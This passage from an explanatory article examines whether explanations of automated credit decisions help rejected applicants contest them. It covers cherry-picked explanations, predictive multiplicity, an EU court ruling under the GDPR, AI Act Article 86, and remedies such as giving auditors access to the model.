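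Detection is almost impossible from explanations alone, because any explanation could have been the first choice of some combination of model and method. It is sometimes possible if the provider has said what type of model it uses. Suppose rejected applicants pool their explanations and find that an income above 50,000 leads to approval for one gender and rejection for the other. A simple linear model can't behave that way, so a lender that claims to use one has misdescribed its procedure.

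The paper concludes that checking explanations after the fact is not enough. An auditor can confirm that the stated procedure could have produced an explanation, but not that the provider disclosed everything it tried.

### What does someone contesting a decision need?

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two things a rejected person might want, *recourse* and *contestation*. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the decision was right and looks for changes that would lead to a different one. Someone contesting the decision thinks it may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it. Advice to find a guarantor offers recourse, but it doesn't help an applicant who thinks they should have got the loan without changing anything.

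An explanation that reveals something absurd about a model is weaker grounds for contesting a decision than people often assume. For example, LIME might show that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when an explanation conflicts with the applicant's intuition in this way, even if the intuition is correct, it shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case. The model may still be right about this applicant and wrong only about slightly different people. They reach similar conclusions for counterfactuals and anchors. Since most models make mistakes somewhere, a lender could reasonably refuse to change its decision on this evidence.

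They recommend three other kinds of evidence:

- Incorrect data. If the applicant did have a guarantor but the lender lost the form, correcting the record reverses the decision.
- Overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model never considered. The applicant might have a signed contract for a much better-paid job.
- Predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the person.

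For the third kind, suppose the lender could equally well have trained any of 100 models, of which 70 reject the applicant and 30 approve. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is right, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. This figure applies to the lender's way of choosing a model. It is not the probability that this particular rejection is wrong, though it does suggest that the rejection was partly due to luck.

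For overruling evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible predictions make no more mistakes on average when they use additional facts. But the proof assumes that the lender has those facts about everyone. In practice, applicants will mostly send evidence that helps them, so the lender has to allow for cherry-picking. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account fits best when both sides want an accurate decision, and leave open what to do when the two sides' interests conflict.

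Their criticism of explanations applies to disputes about accuracy, and they set aside ethical objections. "You would have got the loan if you had been born here" shows that the rule treated the applicant differently because of their birthplace. That is the applicant's whole complaint, so the explanation doesn't also need to show that they would have repaid the loan. A counterfactual can be exactly what this applicant needs, if the lender discloses the right one.

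### What does the law require?

In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer in Austria who couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. But the agency's own account of her data suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The Court ruled that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in this position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". In effect, "actually applied" means that the explanation must be faithful. It also has to be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just hand over a formula or describe every step of the calculation, and in effect has to select what to include.

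The Court said people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, so a lender that relied on place of birth should have to disclose that. But it also said a national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. If a court accepted a single counterfactual about guarantors, the lender's reliance on place of birth might stay hidden.

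The Court saw the main purpose of the right as enabling people to contest automated decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may therefore also entitle people to test the model with altered data and to learn about predictive multiplicity, though the judgment doesn't go that far.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" if an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

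It is unclear whether a rejected borrower can use this right yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, doesn't list Article 86 among the delayed provisions. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply to uses such as credit assessment until 2 December 2027.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accepts two methods of selecting the reasons in a rejection notice. A lender that could switch methods between applicants could choose whichever gave the less embarrassing reasons.

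### Which remedies would help?

Fixed selection rules would remove much of this freedom. The cherry-picking paper recommends that each industry agree on standards for models, explanation methods and utility functions. Providers would also publish their random seeds, or use a set fixed in advance, and report the search's length in steps instead of minutes so that others could repeat it. This would stop a lender from choosing a rule after seeing the candidate explanations, but an industry could still agree on a rule that always hides place of birth. A good standard would therefore also require lenders to report any legally protected characteristic that could have changed the outcome by itself.

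Disclosing alternatives would help people who know what they are looking for. For the loan rule, a lender could list every smallest change in a few lines. For a large model, the full list may be too long to compute, let alone read, and an applicant can't tell whether a shorter list is complete. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU for guidelines that would link explanations to enforcement and redress. Without such a link, even an applicant who receives the birthplace explanation may be unable to act on it.

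The most promising remedy is to give auditors access to the model itself. An auditor who can run the model can take 1,000 rejected applications, change only the place of birth, and count how many the model now approves. They don't have to work out whether the lender cherry-picked its explanations. Trade secrets need not prevent this. The Court of Justice held that a company claiming such secrets must still give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the individual may see.

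Changing only the applicant's birthplace will reveal nothing if the model uses a stand-in for it, such as the country that issued the applicant's first bank card, so the auditor also has to compare outcomes between groups. The auditor also has to confirm that the model being tested is the one that made the decisions, for instance by rerunning past applications and comparing the results with the letters the lender sent.
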